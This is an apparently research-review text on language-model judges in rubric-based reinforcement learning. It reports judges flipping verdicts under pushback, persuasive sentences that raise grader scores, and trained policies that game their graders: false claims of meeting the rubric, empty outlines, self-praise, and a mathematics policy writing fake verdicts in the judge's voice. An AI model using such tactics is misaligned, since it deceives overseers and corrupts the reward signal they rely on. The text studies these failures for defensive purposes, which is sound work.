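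The flat assertion produced the strangest result. It gave no reasons but succeeded 85% of the time, while a formal message that also contained only the answer succeeded 24% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual assertiveness. But the formal message also asked the model to weigh the new information against its earlier analysis. The casual one didn't, so the model may have treated the assertion as an instruction.

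Even the flat assertion improved accuracy on average, but only because the models had started out wrong on half of the questions. At these acceptance rates, the flat assertion would lower accuracy if the original answer were right in more than about 55% of disputes. The threshold for the side-by-side comparison is 64%.

### Contesting a judge's verdict

The models in that experiment had answered a question themselves. In Dutta and Moharir's *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini instead judged which of two answers to a prompt was better, for 100 pairs. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when they received the identical request again, and none after a neutral invitation to reconsider. When the follow-up argued for the answer the judge had rejected, they changed 49% of verdicts. Saying that outside experts disagreed was the most effective approach, changing 74% of verdicts.

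In a second version of the experiment, the challenges argued for an answer picked without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of them supported that verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed. The judges ended with the recommended answer 49.4% of the time, slightly less often than after a neutral request (51.3%), which implies that about half of the changes went against the recommendation. These challenges changed some verdicts but did not move them toward the recommended answer overall, so a policy would gain nothing from text with this effect.

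Newer judges also change their verdicts under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a request was unsafe or whether a machine had written a text. Repeating the request, adding a random string or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. On yes-or-no verdicts, one expression of mild doubt changed 14%, a counterargument 19%, a claim of expert disagreement 22% and an invented consensus of three reviewers 32%.

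When another model wrote new arguments in response to the judge, 31% of yes-or-no verdicts had changed after one turn and 55% after ten. The paper's task-by-task table gives higher rates for these arguments, from 62% to 91%. The researchers deliberately selected borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the rate with model-written arguments was almost the same.

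Where correct labels existed, most of the changes moved the verdict away from the label (56% to 63% under scripted pressure, and 70% under the adaptive persuader). These figures don't necessarily show that the judges preferred bad arguments, because if a judge is usually right, even random changes to its verdicts will mostly be for the worse. In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, the judges abandoned 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. But 68% of the verdicts had been right to begin with, so 64% of the changes were for the worse.

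A model may also agree without revising its assessment. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants, with a simulated user who insisted on a false belief for up to 25 turns. Four recent commercial models ended up asserting the falsehood on 65% to 97% of questions. When a model gave in and its reasoning trace was available, the trace still contained the correct position at least half of the time.

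### AI reviewers and evidence-free replies

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested how AI reviewers respond to rebuttals. They had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected and the rest accepted at three levels of distinction. A program then answered each review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. On a ten-point scale, Gemini's scores rose by 0.42 on average and GPT's by 0.65, and no score fell. The article gives the share of submissions whose scores rose as 81% in its text and 89% in a figure caption.

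Human reviewers at the same conference raised 23% of their scores, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because many of the human reviewers never had a discussion with the authors. The AI reviewers raised their scores without any new evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttal rounds and suggests sycophancy as a possible reason.

Confident language in the papers themselves slightly lowered the scores, although the same two models had yielded to a confident reply. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewrote the papers' key claims more boldly, scores fell by 0.10 points for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT. Cautious rewriting lowered them by 0.52 and 0.26 points, respectively. This matters for RLAIF because a policy in the ordinary training loop can put persuasive language only in its answer.

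### Persuasive sentences inside an answer

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive sentences change the scores that language-model judges give. GPT-4o wrote plausible but faulty solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with errors of arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, once as written and once with a persuasive sentence added. The added sentences used seven kinds of persuasion, with five wordings of each.

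Hwang and colleagues' main results cover four judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), which makes 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique. They averaged the gains only over combinations in which the score rose. The last column of the table averages the change in score over all 24, including those in which it fell.

| Technique | Content of the added sentence | Rises, out of 24 | Average where it rose | Average of all 24 |
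|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fairness in return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Approval fits the judge's role as a logical model | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
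| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The work is flawed but the writer tried hard | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Even the most effective technique added only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Flattery did almost nothing on average, and appeals to popularity or pity were slightly counterproductive. The larger problem was how the judges scored the faulty solutions with no persuasion at all, since their averages ranged from 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. (Some of that credit was legitimate, because the instructions also asked about clarity and completeness.)

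The judges differed more than the averages suggest. Across the seven techniques, persuasion raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave by 2.4% overall and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.7%. A claim of majority support lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as the judge in their training loop, mostly resisted persuasion, giving higher scores in only 11 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. But in the *MetaRubric* deletion experiment, it usually still credited content that had been deleted from the answer.

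Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the consistency technique raised scores by an average of 3.7% at 1 billion parameters, 8.5% at 3 billion, 7.9% at 7 billion, 2.4% at 14 billion and 4.0% at 72 billion. However, the largest single increase came from one of the smallest judges, Llama 3.2 1B, which raised its scores on 40 competition problems by 53% when the solution included a claim of expert approval.

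Combining techniques had a bigger effect. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, adding both the consistency and identity sentences raised scores by 7.8% on average, compared with 3.9% for their separate effects added together. When this judge compared two solutions, adding the consistency sentence to one raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all the extra wins had been ties without it.

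On one benchmark, Hwang and colleagues also told one judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. The warning reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language appeared in the judge's justification.

The experiment compared each persuasive version with the bare solution, so it can't separate persuasion from the effect of adding any sentence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) included a control for added text in tests of judges that work as agents. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of equal length. Notes phrased as facts influenced the judge far more than notes phrased as requests to check, and "definitely" worked better than "might". On four of five datasets,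 false claims of failure misled the judges more often than false claims of success. A policy gains nothing by claiming that its own answer failed, so the claims most useful to it may also be the ones less likely to mislead judges.

Other studies find similar effects from cues unrelated to quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that cues of length and confidence changed judges' decisions about identical summaries. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as coming from experts, but their explanations rarely mentioned the labels. Developers who read a judge's explanations could therefore miss what had influenced its decision.

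### Persuasion compared with ordinary noise

Judges also give inconsistent verdicts for no apparent reason. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes running the judge of a chatbot benchmark twice on the same answers with the same settings. The total score moved by only about a point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores to inconsistency within a single judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the amount of inconsistency varied roughly forty-fold across four judges.

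Contradicting a judge changes its verdicts far more than this noise does, at least where researchers measured both on the same material. Dutta and Moharir found changes of 49% under challenge and 1% on repetition. *Jagged Judges* found changes of 32% on yes-or-no verdicts after a claim of consensus, against 2% to 9% for meaningless changes to the prompt. The effect of a persuasive sentence inside an answer is harder to distinguish from noise. For many judges, a shift of a tenth of a point is probably less than the difference between two gradings of the same answer, and some of the one or two per cent changes for individual benchmarks may be chance.

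A small effect can still matter in training if it is consistent. A persuasive sentence adds to the bias term in the formula that splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentence adds 0.1 to the score and that repeated gradings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group of 16 equally good answers, half of them with the sentence, the difference between the two halves will average 0.1 with a standard error of 0.25, so the effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Over 100 such groups, the standard error falls to 0.025, and the effect is clear.

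Taking several votes from the same judge reduces noise in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a majority of 11 votes would cut wrong outcomes from about 14 to 5 in every 100 comparisons. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated. It also found that stronger judges still favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, though less than weaker ones do.

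### What a policy could exploit

The largest effects in these experiments depend on a follow-up message, which the ordinary RLAIF loop doesn't allow. *Jagged Judges* acknowledges that most judges in use probably never receive one. The results are more relevant to systems that allow appeals, and to debate training in which the policy writes a rebuttal, although a debate judge reads the rebuttal before giving a verdict and so has none to retract.

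The experiments on text inside the answer show that some judges would reward persuasion, but not that a policy would discover it, because the experimenters inserted the persuasive sentence into every answer. The most effective technique in Hwang and colleagues' study was to mention the judge's past decisions. A policy solving mathematics problems may almost never do this, in which case GRPO would have no chance to reinforce it. It would be much more natural for the policy to write that the solution has been checked.

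Claims of majority support lowered the scores that GPT-4o gave as a judge, so training against it would tend to discourage them. The same claims raised the scores given by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge on five of the six benchmarks, so a policy trained against that judge could learn to make them.

Tests with hand-written sentences may also underestimate what a search could achieve. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting that made only superficial edits raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies to reviewers, and reports an 18.3% improvement over base models. Persuading reviewers was that model's assigned task, whereas a policy rewarded for good medical advice or correct derivations would have to discover persuasion by chance.

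## Answers that claim to have met the rubric

At least two policies have learned during rubric-based training to claim that their answers meet the rubric, without being instructed to persuade the judge. The better-documented case comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues, who trained small models to answer science questions. In one run, three-quarters of the answers came to contain phrases about the rubric or the answer's own correctness, and many of those answers lacked the content the rubric required. Such phrases were rare in a parallel run with the same judge.

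### Two ways to prepare a policy

Reinforcement learning works poorly when the policy rarely writes a good answer, so developers often train the policy on a stronger model's output first. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Their main policies were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was the 32-billion-parameter version. They gave the rubric for each question only to the teacher.

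In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes four complete answers to each question and the policy learns to reproduce them word for word. The teacher's instructions contain the rubric with its weights and tell the teacher to maximise the total score. They also forbid it to mention the rubric, points or scoring.

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the answer itself. At each position, the teacher reads the question, the rubric and everything the policy has written so far, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

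$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the rubric and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the policy's probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. In practice the calculation covers the teacher's 256 most probable tokens. The policy gets guidance on its own text, including its mistakes, but never copies a whole answer.

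Each prepared policy then went through rubric-based reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, Qwen3-32B marked every criterion as met or not met, and a variant of GRPO updated the policy. The comparison of compliance claims used RubricHub Science, which has 28,918 training questions on science and technology.

### Scores before and after regrading

Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for keywords and phrases that mention the rubric or describe the answer as correct, well structured or long enough. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers under stricter instructions. The judge was told to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A final check removed credit if the quoted text was missing from the answer or was only a heading or a request for an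 answer. The table shows the results after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

| | Fine-tuned policy | Distilled policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score, original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The search flagged 3,082 of the fine-tuned policy's 4,096 answers. These answers lost about 0.57 each on average and accounted for the entire drop, because the others kept their original scores. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the overall average to 0.422. The check on quotations lowered it by another 0.018.

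The distilled policy rarely claimed compliance, yet it scored higher even under the original grading, so claiming compliance was not the most rewarding way to answer this judge. But reinforcement learning may have had little power to correct the habit once it was established. In 41.2% of the fine-tuned policy's groups, all eight answers received full rubric credit. In those groups, GRPO could learn only from differences in other reward terms, such as a penalty for excessive length.

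### An answer that describes a derivation

One statistical physics question asked the policy to derive the Boltzmann distribution and the partition function $Z$ for a system whose parts must stay a minimum distance apart. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system in thermal equilibrium is in a particular arrangement, and $Z$ is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1.

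Wang, Shi and colleagues print part of the fine-tuned policy's answer. According to this excerpt, a combinatorial count "is first presented", the partition function follows and the distribution "is derived", but the excerpt contains none of the three. It then describes the answer as factual, clearly labelled and "at least 7000 words long", and ends by stating that the response meets the rubric criteria. The judge gave the answer a score of 1.000.

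The statement about length was almost certainly false. In the default settings, the judge could process at most 8,192 tokens, including the question and the rubric, and the 7,000 English words that the policy claimed to have written would normally take up more than that.

The distilled policy gave formulas:

$$Z=\sum_{\{n_i\}} e^{-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i\epsilon_i}, \qquad P(\{n_i\})=\frac{e^{-\beta E(\{n_i\})}}{Z}$$

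Here $n_i$ is the number of objects at position $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is the energy of an object there, $E$ is the total energy and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The answer restricts the sum to arrangements in which neighbouring objects satisfy $i_{k+1}-i_k>D$. The judge gave the answer a score of 0.648.

This lower score may well have been fair. The formulas are the general definitions with the constraint attached, and a full derivation would also work out the constraint's effect. For example, there are $\binom{M-(N-1)D}{N}$ ways to place $N$ objects on a row of $M$ sites with at least $D$ empty sites between neighbours, because removing $D$ sites from each of the $N-1$ gaps leaves an ordinary choice of $N$ sites. The fine-tuned policy's answer includes a promise of a combinatorial count, but the printed part doesn't contain one. So the judge's clear mistake was giving that answer 1.000.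 The two answers came from different runs, but if they had been in the same group, GRPO would have reinforced the description and discouraged the formulas.

### What the regrading measures

The 75.2% is the share of answers that contain certain phrases, not the share that make false claims. A sentence such as "each section is clearly labeled" may be true and harmless, and Wang, Shi and colleagues report no error rate for their phrase matching. The evidence that content was missing comes from the regrading, in which the average flagged answer lost more than half of the available credit.

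The stricter grading also covered the two policies unequally, reaching three-quarters of the fine-tuned policy's answers but only 1.7% of the distilled policy's. The rest kept the original judge's scores, even though an answer can omit required content without using any of the listed phrases. The distilled policy's few flagged answers lost roughly 0.3 each, so its average might have fallen noticeably if the judge had regraded all of its answers.

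Regrading with the same judge has the advantage that only the grading procedure changed, whereas a different judge might also have had higher standards or been better at physics. Qwen3-32B could evidently identify much of the missing content when its instructions required it to check. But any weaknesses that persist under the new instructions would affect both gradings, so the regraded score isn't an independent reference check. The new procedure also changed two things at once. Its demand for quotations can lower the score of an honest answer whose support is spread over several paragraphs, even if the answer makes no claims about itself.

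The drop in score also doesn't show how much credit the claims themselves produced, because a lenient judge may credit missing content without them. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their own training runs, and in 17.9% of them the judge had inferred a required statement that the answer never made. Isolating the effect of the claims would require deleting them and regrading the answers under the original instructions. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead regraded flagged answers with the judge told to look for evidence, which measures all the credit that the judge could not support.

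The difference between the policies was much smaller when a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also instructed to give no credit for claims alone, graded every answer to 500 questions kept out of training. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the fine-tuned policy scored 0.815 after reinforcement learning and the distilled policy 0.829. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 0.682 and 0.735. Reinforcement learning had improved the fine-tuned policies too. After fine-tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter policy had scored 0.682 and the 3-billion-parameter policy 0.606.

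These results are hard to reconcile with a fall to 0.404. GPT-4o-mini may have been too lenient, because its instructions let it withdraw credit only if it classified the whole answer as a confirmed case of reward hacking and was highly confident. The answers also came from different questions, were sampled with less randomness, and possibly came from an earlier stage of training. There is good evidence that the claims grew and that Qwen3-32B gave many flagged answers credit it could not justify, but the size of the loss in quality is much less certain.

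### Where the claims came from

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy learned these claims from the teacher's answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. On their account, the teacher may have added such claims to otherwise good answers, the fine-tuned policy learned to write both, and the judge later rewarded the claims even without a good answer. Distillation may pass on fewer of these claims because it never trains the policy to reproduce a complete teacher answer.

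Some of the evidence fits this account. Both policies had the same judge, rubrics and reinforcement learning method, so the judge's weakness alone cannot explain the difference between them. The claims also became more common during reinforcement learning, as they would if the judge's scores were reinforcing a habit that began as an occasional phrase.

The teacher's instructions complicate the account, because they prohibited mentioning the rubric, but the policy's answer in the physics example mentions it outright. The teacher may sometimes have mentioned the rubric anyway. It may also have written milder sentences, such as "this response covers the full derivation", which reinforcement learning then made more explicit. Counting the claims in the teacher's answers would help to show which happened, but Wang, Shi and colleagues don't report a count.

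They also trained policies by reinforcement learning with no preparation, and these scored 0.620 and 0.651 on the held-out questions. They give no rate of compliance claims for these policies either. If the claims had become more common there too, that would show the teacher's answers weren't needed for the increase.

Fine-tuning and distillation had other effects that could influence the rate of claims. In tests on health questions, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter policy had lower token entropy, so its choice of words varied less. Less varied answers give GRPO fewer alternatives to reinforce, so the policy might keep making empty claims for longer once they start to earn reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues discuss entropy as a possible reason some policies improved more than others, but do not test whether it affects the rate of claims.

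In a further run with different instructions, the teacher had the rubric and was asked to write a complete answer, but was not told to maximise the score. After fine-tuning on these answers and further reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly wrote outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the implications for performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave this outline 30 out of 30.

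To find such answers, Wang, Shi and colleagues flagged any response with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This rule can also catch legitimate how-to advice. By step 896, it flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers. Regrading that required the content to be present lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A distilled policy produced few such bulleted outlines, and regrading barely changed its scores.

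An outline never states that the answer is complete, so it isn't a compliance claim, but it exploits the same leniency because the judge treats a mention of the content as the content itself. A teacher that had read "the response discusses wear leveling" could easily have written "discuss wear leveling", and the policy could have learned the form from the teacher. The result suggests that the teacher's instructions affect which shortcut a policy develops, and that removing the pressure to maximise the score doesn't prevent all shortcuts. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison rests on one reported run with each set of instructions, measured at different steps, and Wang, Shi and colleagues don't say how often compliance claims appeared alongside the outlines.

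### Compliance claims without a rubric-reading teacher

A second case shows that a policy can start claiming compliance without learning from a teacher that has seen the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly with GRPO, using rewards from the judge Rubric-ARM. The resulting policy explicitly claimed compliance in 56 of its 541 IFEval answers. The paper also counted compliance statements across 1,200 answers to MulDimIF, another set of instructions that a program can check. It repeated the training with three other sources of reward, including two versions of its own judge, ReVeR, which runs programs to check requirements such as word limits.

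| Source of reward | Answers with a compliance statement | Accuracy on MulDimIF |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained policy) | 14 | 51.7% |
| Rubric-RM | 47 | 51.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | 228 | 39.3% |
| ReVeR, first version | 20 | 58.7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 25 | 55.6% |

With Rubric-ARM, the share of answers containing a compliance statement rose from 1.2% to 19%, while accuracy fell by more than 12 points. In this experiment the policy wrote six answers to each prompt, so at the untrained policy's rate about one group in fifteen would have contained a compliance statement from the start. (The training prompts were different, so the actual rate may have been higher or lower.)

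Rubric-ARM did no such damage when the researchers used it to choose pairs of answers for training. The untrained policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, Rubric-ARM picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer the best. Accuracy on MulDimIF rose to 54.4%. In this procedure the judge chooses only among answers written before training, whereas in GRPO it keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes, which gives a successful phrase many opportunities to spread. For policies trained on such pairs, the paper reports the number of compliance statements only for the two versions of ReVeR (17 and 24 in 1,200 answers), so it is unknown whether the statements stayed rare with Rubric-ARM.

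The paper doesn't measure how much the statements added to Rubric-ARM's reward. They became common alongside other changes, such as more closing summaries and more answers that opened with a heading or a bold line, and any of these could account for the extra reward. The style as a whole also raised scores from a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark scored by a language model, the policy's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0. Adjusting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5.

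Each model in this comparison was trained only once, so the contrast with Rubric-RM, which also compares answers by reading them, could be partly due to chance. Still, the result makes it unlikely that compliance claims require fine-tuning on answers from a teacher that reads the rubric. Such fine-tuning may be one of several ways to make the claims frequent enough for training to reinforce them.

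### Earlier reports of self-praise

Developers had noticed self-praise in rubric-based training before anyone measured how often it occurred. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on open-ended tasks, many of them creative or emotional, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that concentrated on a few skills, the reward rose sharply without real improvement. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with abnormally high rewards. They then wrote a filter for two of these patterns, opening praise of the user's question and praise of the answer itself, and gave any answer it caught a score of zero.

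Their paper doesn't reproduce any self-praising answers from the early runs. It does give sample sentences in the filter's instructions, such as "This is a great question" and "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response". These may come from real answers, or the researchers may have made them up as examples of what the filter should catch.

Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how often the policy praised itself or how much the praise changed its scores. They report that the filter made training more stable and allowed longer runs, but give no figures. The praise appeared in answers with suspiciously high rewards, but we can't tell whether it caused those rewards or was part of the policy's usual style without knowing how common it was in ordinary answers.

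Praise of the question may have worked in another way, by exploiting the rubric. Under the rubric for creative and empathetic tasks, the judge assesses whether an answer makes a genuine connection with the user. A compliment could earn credit on that criterion without persuading the judge that the rest of the answer was any better.

Later papers describe the finding more confidently. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites Huang and colleagues for the observation that policies learn to praise themselves, and adds that such praise often misleads the judge. Its example is the sentence "The following advice is the most relevant". The first version of Huang and colleagues' paper contains neither that sentence nor any test of whether the praise misled the judge.

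Mahmoud and colleagues mention another early case, in an instruction-following project called *AdvancedIF*. They report that its models produced verbose self-evaluations that fooled the judge, and that the developers proposed extra rubric criteria to discourage this. They summarize the case in one sentence and don't say how common the self-evaluations were or how much they raised the scores.

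## A mathematics model that speaks in the judge's voice

In the single-player runs by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the policy wrote its own verdict, which the policies that claimed to meet their rubrics had left to the judge. Its solutions to mathematics problems came to include commentary written as if by the judge, or by a critic who could find nothing wrong. Well before the end of training, almost every answer contained some of this commentary, and the judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer than at the start.

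### The training run

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that was not updated during training. The researchers chose a weaker judge because they expect developers to use existing models to grade the training of more capable ones. When the judge attempted the held-out problems itself, it answered 66.7% correctly. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

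The problems came from a proprietary collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The policy reasoned in a hidden section, then wrote a visible solution with a boxed final answer. The judge received only the question and the visible solution. The reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the final answer. The correct answers served only as a reference check.

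The wording of the instructions matters. The appendix prints one standard solver prompt, which tells the policy that a judge "must be convinced of your correctness", that an opponent named Bob will look for errors, and that its reasoning must be "exceptionally legible" for it to "win the debate and be rewarded". Bob never took part in the single-player runs. The judge's prompt for those runs said that he was absent but stood to win if the answer was wrong, and it told the judge to ignore persuasive language.

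### Reward, reliability and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares yes-or-no verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $b$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, $c$ the number of right answers it rejects, and $d$ the number of wrong answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth. For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 70. If it also accepts 5 of the 30 wrong answers, the MCC is 0.88. If it accepts 25 of them, the MCC drops to 0.35, although three-quarters of its verdicts are still correct.

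In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy peaked early and then declined. Across three runs with different random seeds, peak accuracy on held-out problems averaged 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained directly on the correct answers. Training on the judge's votes therefore improved the policy's mathematics enough for it to overtake the judge, then made it worse. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward, which gave no sign of when to stop training.

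Kenton and colleagues write in their summary that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried, including one that showed the judge two solutions at once and one that made the policy write in numbered steps. They didn't examine the answers from those two variants in detail, so it is unknown whether the imitation appeared there too.

The policy also applied what it learned from the judge to new problems. A policy trained on correct answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was far smaller for a policy trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Imitating the judge fits this explanation, because the policy can follow any solution with a remark that the critic has found no flaws. But the gap reflects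 everything that raised the reward, so it doesn't show how well the imitation in particular carried over.

### A wrong answer with its own review

The appendix reproduces one complete answer from the second half of training. In the problem, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, in numerical order, and puts each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

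The policy answered 128. Each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, which gives $2^7$ possibilities, and the policy assumed that letter 9 then arrives and gets typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. If letters 2 and 5 remain, the policy counted only the order 9, 5, 2. The orders 5, 2 and 5, 9, 2 and 5, 2, 9 are possible too. In general, if $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ orders, so the correct total is

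$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

This reasoning takes up only about half of the policy's answer. The policy then writes a review in Bob's voice, in which he approves five steps in turn and "can't find flaws", followed by an explanation in the judge's voice that endorses the count. It alternates between the two voices, adding remarks such as "Easy win". Near the end it checks off the standards in the prompt ("exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)") and repeats "To be rewarded" several times before giving the final answer. The passages in the judge's voice are imitated verdicts, while Bob's are an odd sort of pre-emptive rebuttal because the critic himself says he has no objection.

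The judge accepted the answer. The appendix prints the first of the judge's eight votes, a reply of about 300 words that restates the argument and calls it sound. The reply puts letter 9 last in the typing order, but the policy had put it first, so the judge evidently wasn't following the sequence closely. The reply mentions neither Bob's review nor the explanation written in the judge's name. Both may still have influenced the vote, since judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* rarely mentioned the expert labels that had swayed them. Kenton and colleagues introduce the example as a case of a flawed shortcut and overconfident language, without mentioning the imitation.

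Much of this text reads like planning notes, but it appears in the visible part rather than the hidden section. The prompt asked the policy to prepare for an opponent and a judge, and imagining what each would say is a sensible way to do that in the hidden section. Something similar happened in another experiment, where the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers. Early in training, its solutions sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

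If such notes appeared in a few early solutions and those solutions scored well, training would have made the notes more common. Kenton and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their prompt had supplied both characters before training began. With a plainer prompt, a policy might have produced such passages too rarely for training to reinforce them.

### How common the imitation became

Kenton and colleagues report that the imitation occurred in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. They also list authoritative language, heavy reliance on mathematical shortcuts and declarations that the problem was flawed, but don't say how often these occurred.

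They don't explain how they counted the imitation. They call their analysis of the learned behaviours "partially automated" and give no definition of imitation, sample size or error rate. A single line predicting that the judge will follow the argument might have counted the same as half a page of invented verdicts. The figures are good evidence that imitation became widespread, but don't show how much of a typical answer it took up.

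When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy again wrote commentary about the judge and in the judge's voice, including the line "The judge is convinced". The weakened judge could hardly solve the problems itself, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. The result therefore wasn't peculiar to one judge configuration. But the runs shared a starting policy and, apparently, a solver prompt, so we can infer little from them about how often other policies would do the same.

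Other training runs have produced different behaviour. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also describes policies trained against a frozen judge that had no access to the correct answers. The wrong answers the judge accepted were fluent, confident solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error.

### The judge's shorter replies

During the single-player runs, the judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues describe the later replies as more superficial. The judge tended to repeat the policy's steps and accept claims that the policy hadn't justified. Because the judge never changed, the answers it was reading must have caused the shift.

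For comparison, the appendix includes a long reply from early in the experiment with instructions to answer wrongly. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $n$ and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The policy proposed 1024. The judge calculated the eighth root incorrectly, then stated that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem. When its check still failed, it recalculated, found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the answer. (The correct answer is 4096.) Despite its errors, the judge tested the proposed answer, which it didn't do in the letters problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the policy's working on the roots problem clearly didn't lead to 1024.

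The imitation may have shortened the judge's replies by giving the judge a finished evaluation to repeat. But they also became shorter in all versions of the weakened-judge experiment, including the debate versions, where Kenton and colleagues don't report that the solver imitated anyone. So imitation probably isn't the only cause. The prompt asked for solutions that the judge could follow easily, and a judge may write less about such a solution, whether or not it is right.

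### Whether the imitation earned the reward

Kenton and colleagues say that the imitation and the other habits "are associated with high reward despite incorrect answers". Their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. They don't report deleting the imitation from any answers and having the judge vote again, and no one else seems to have done so. They also didn't regrade the answers under stricter instructions, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did.

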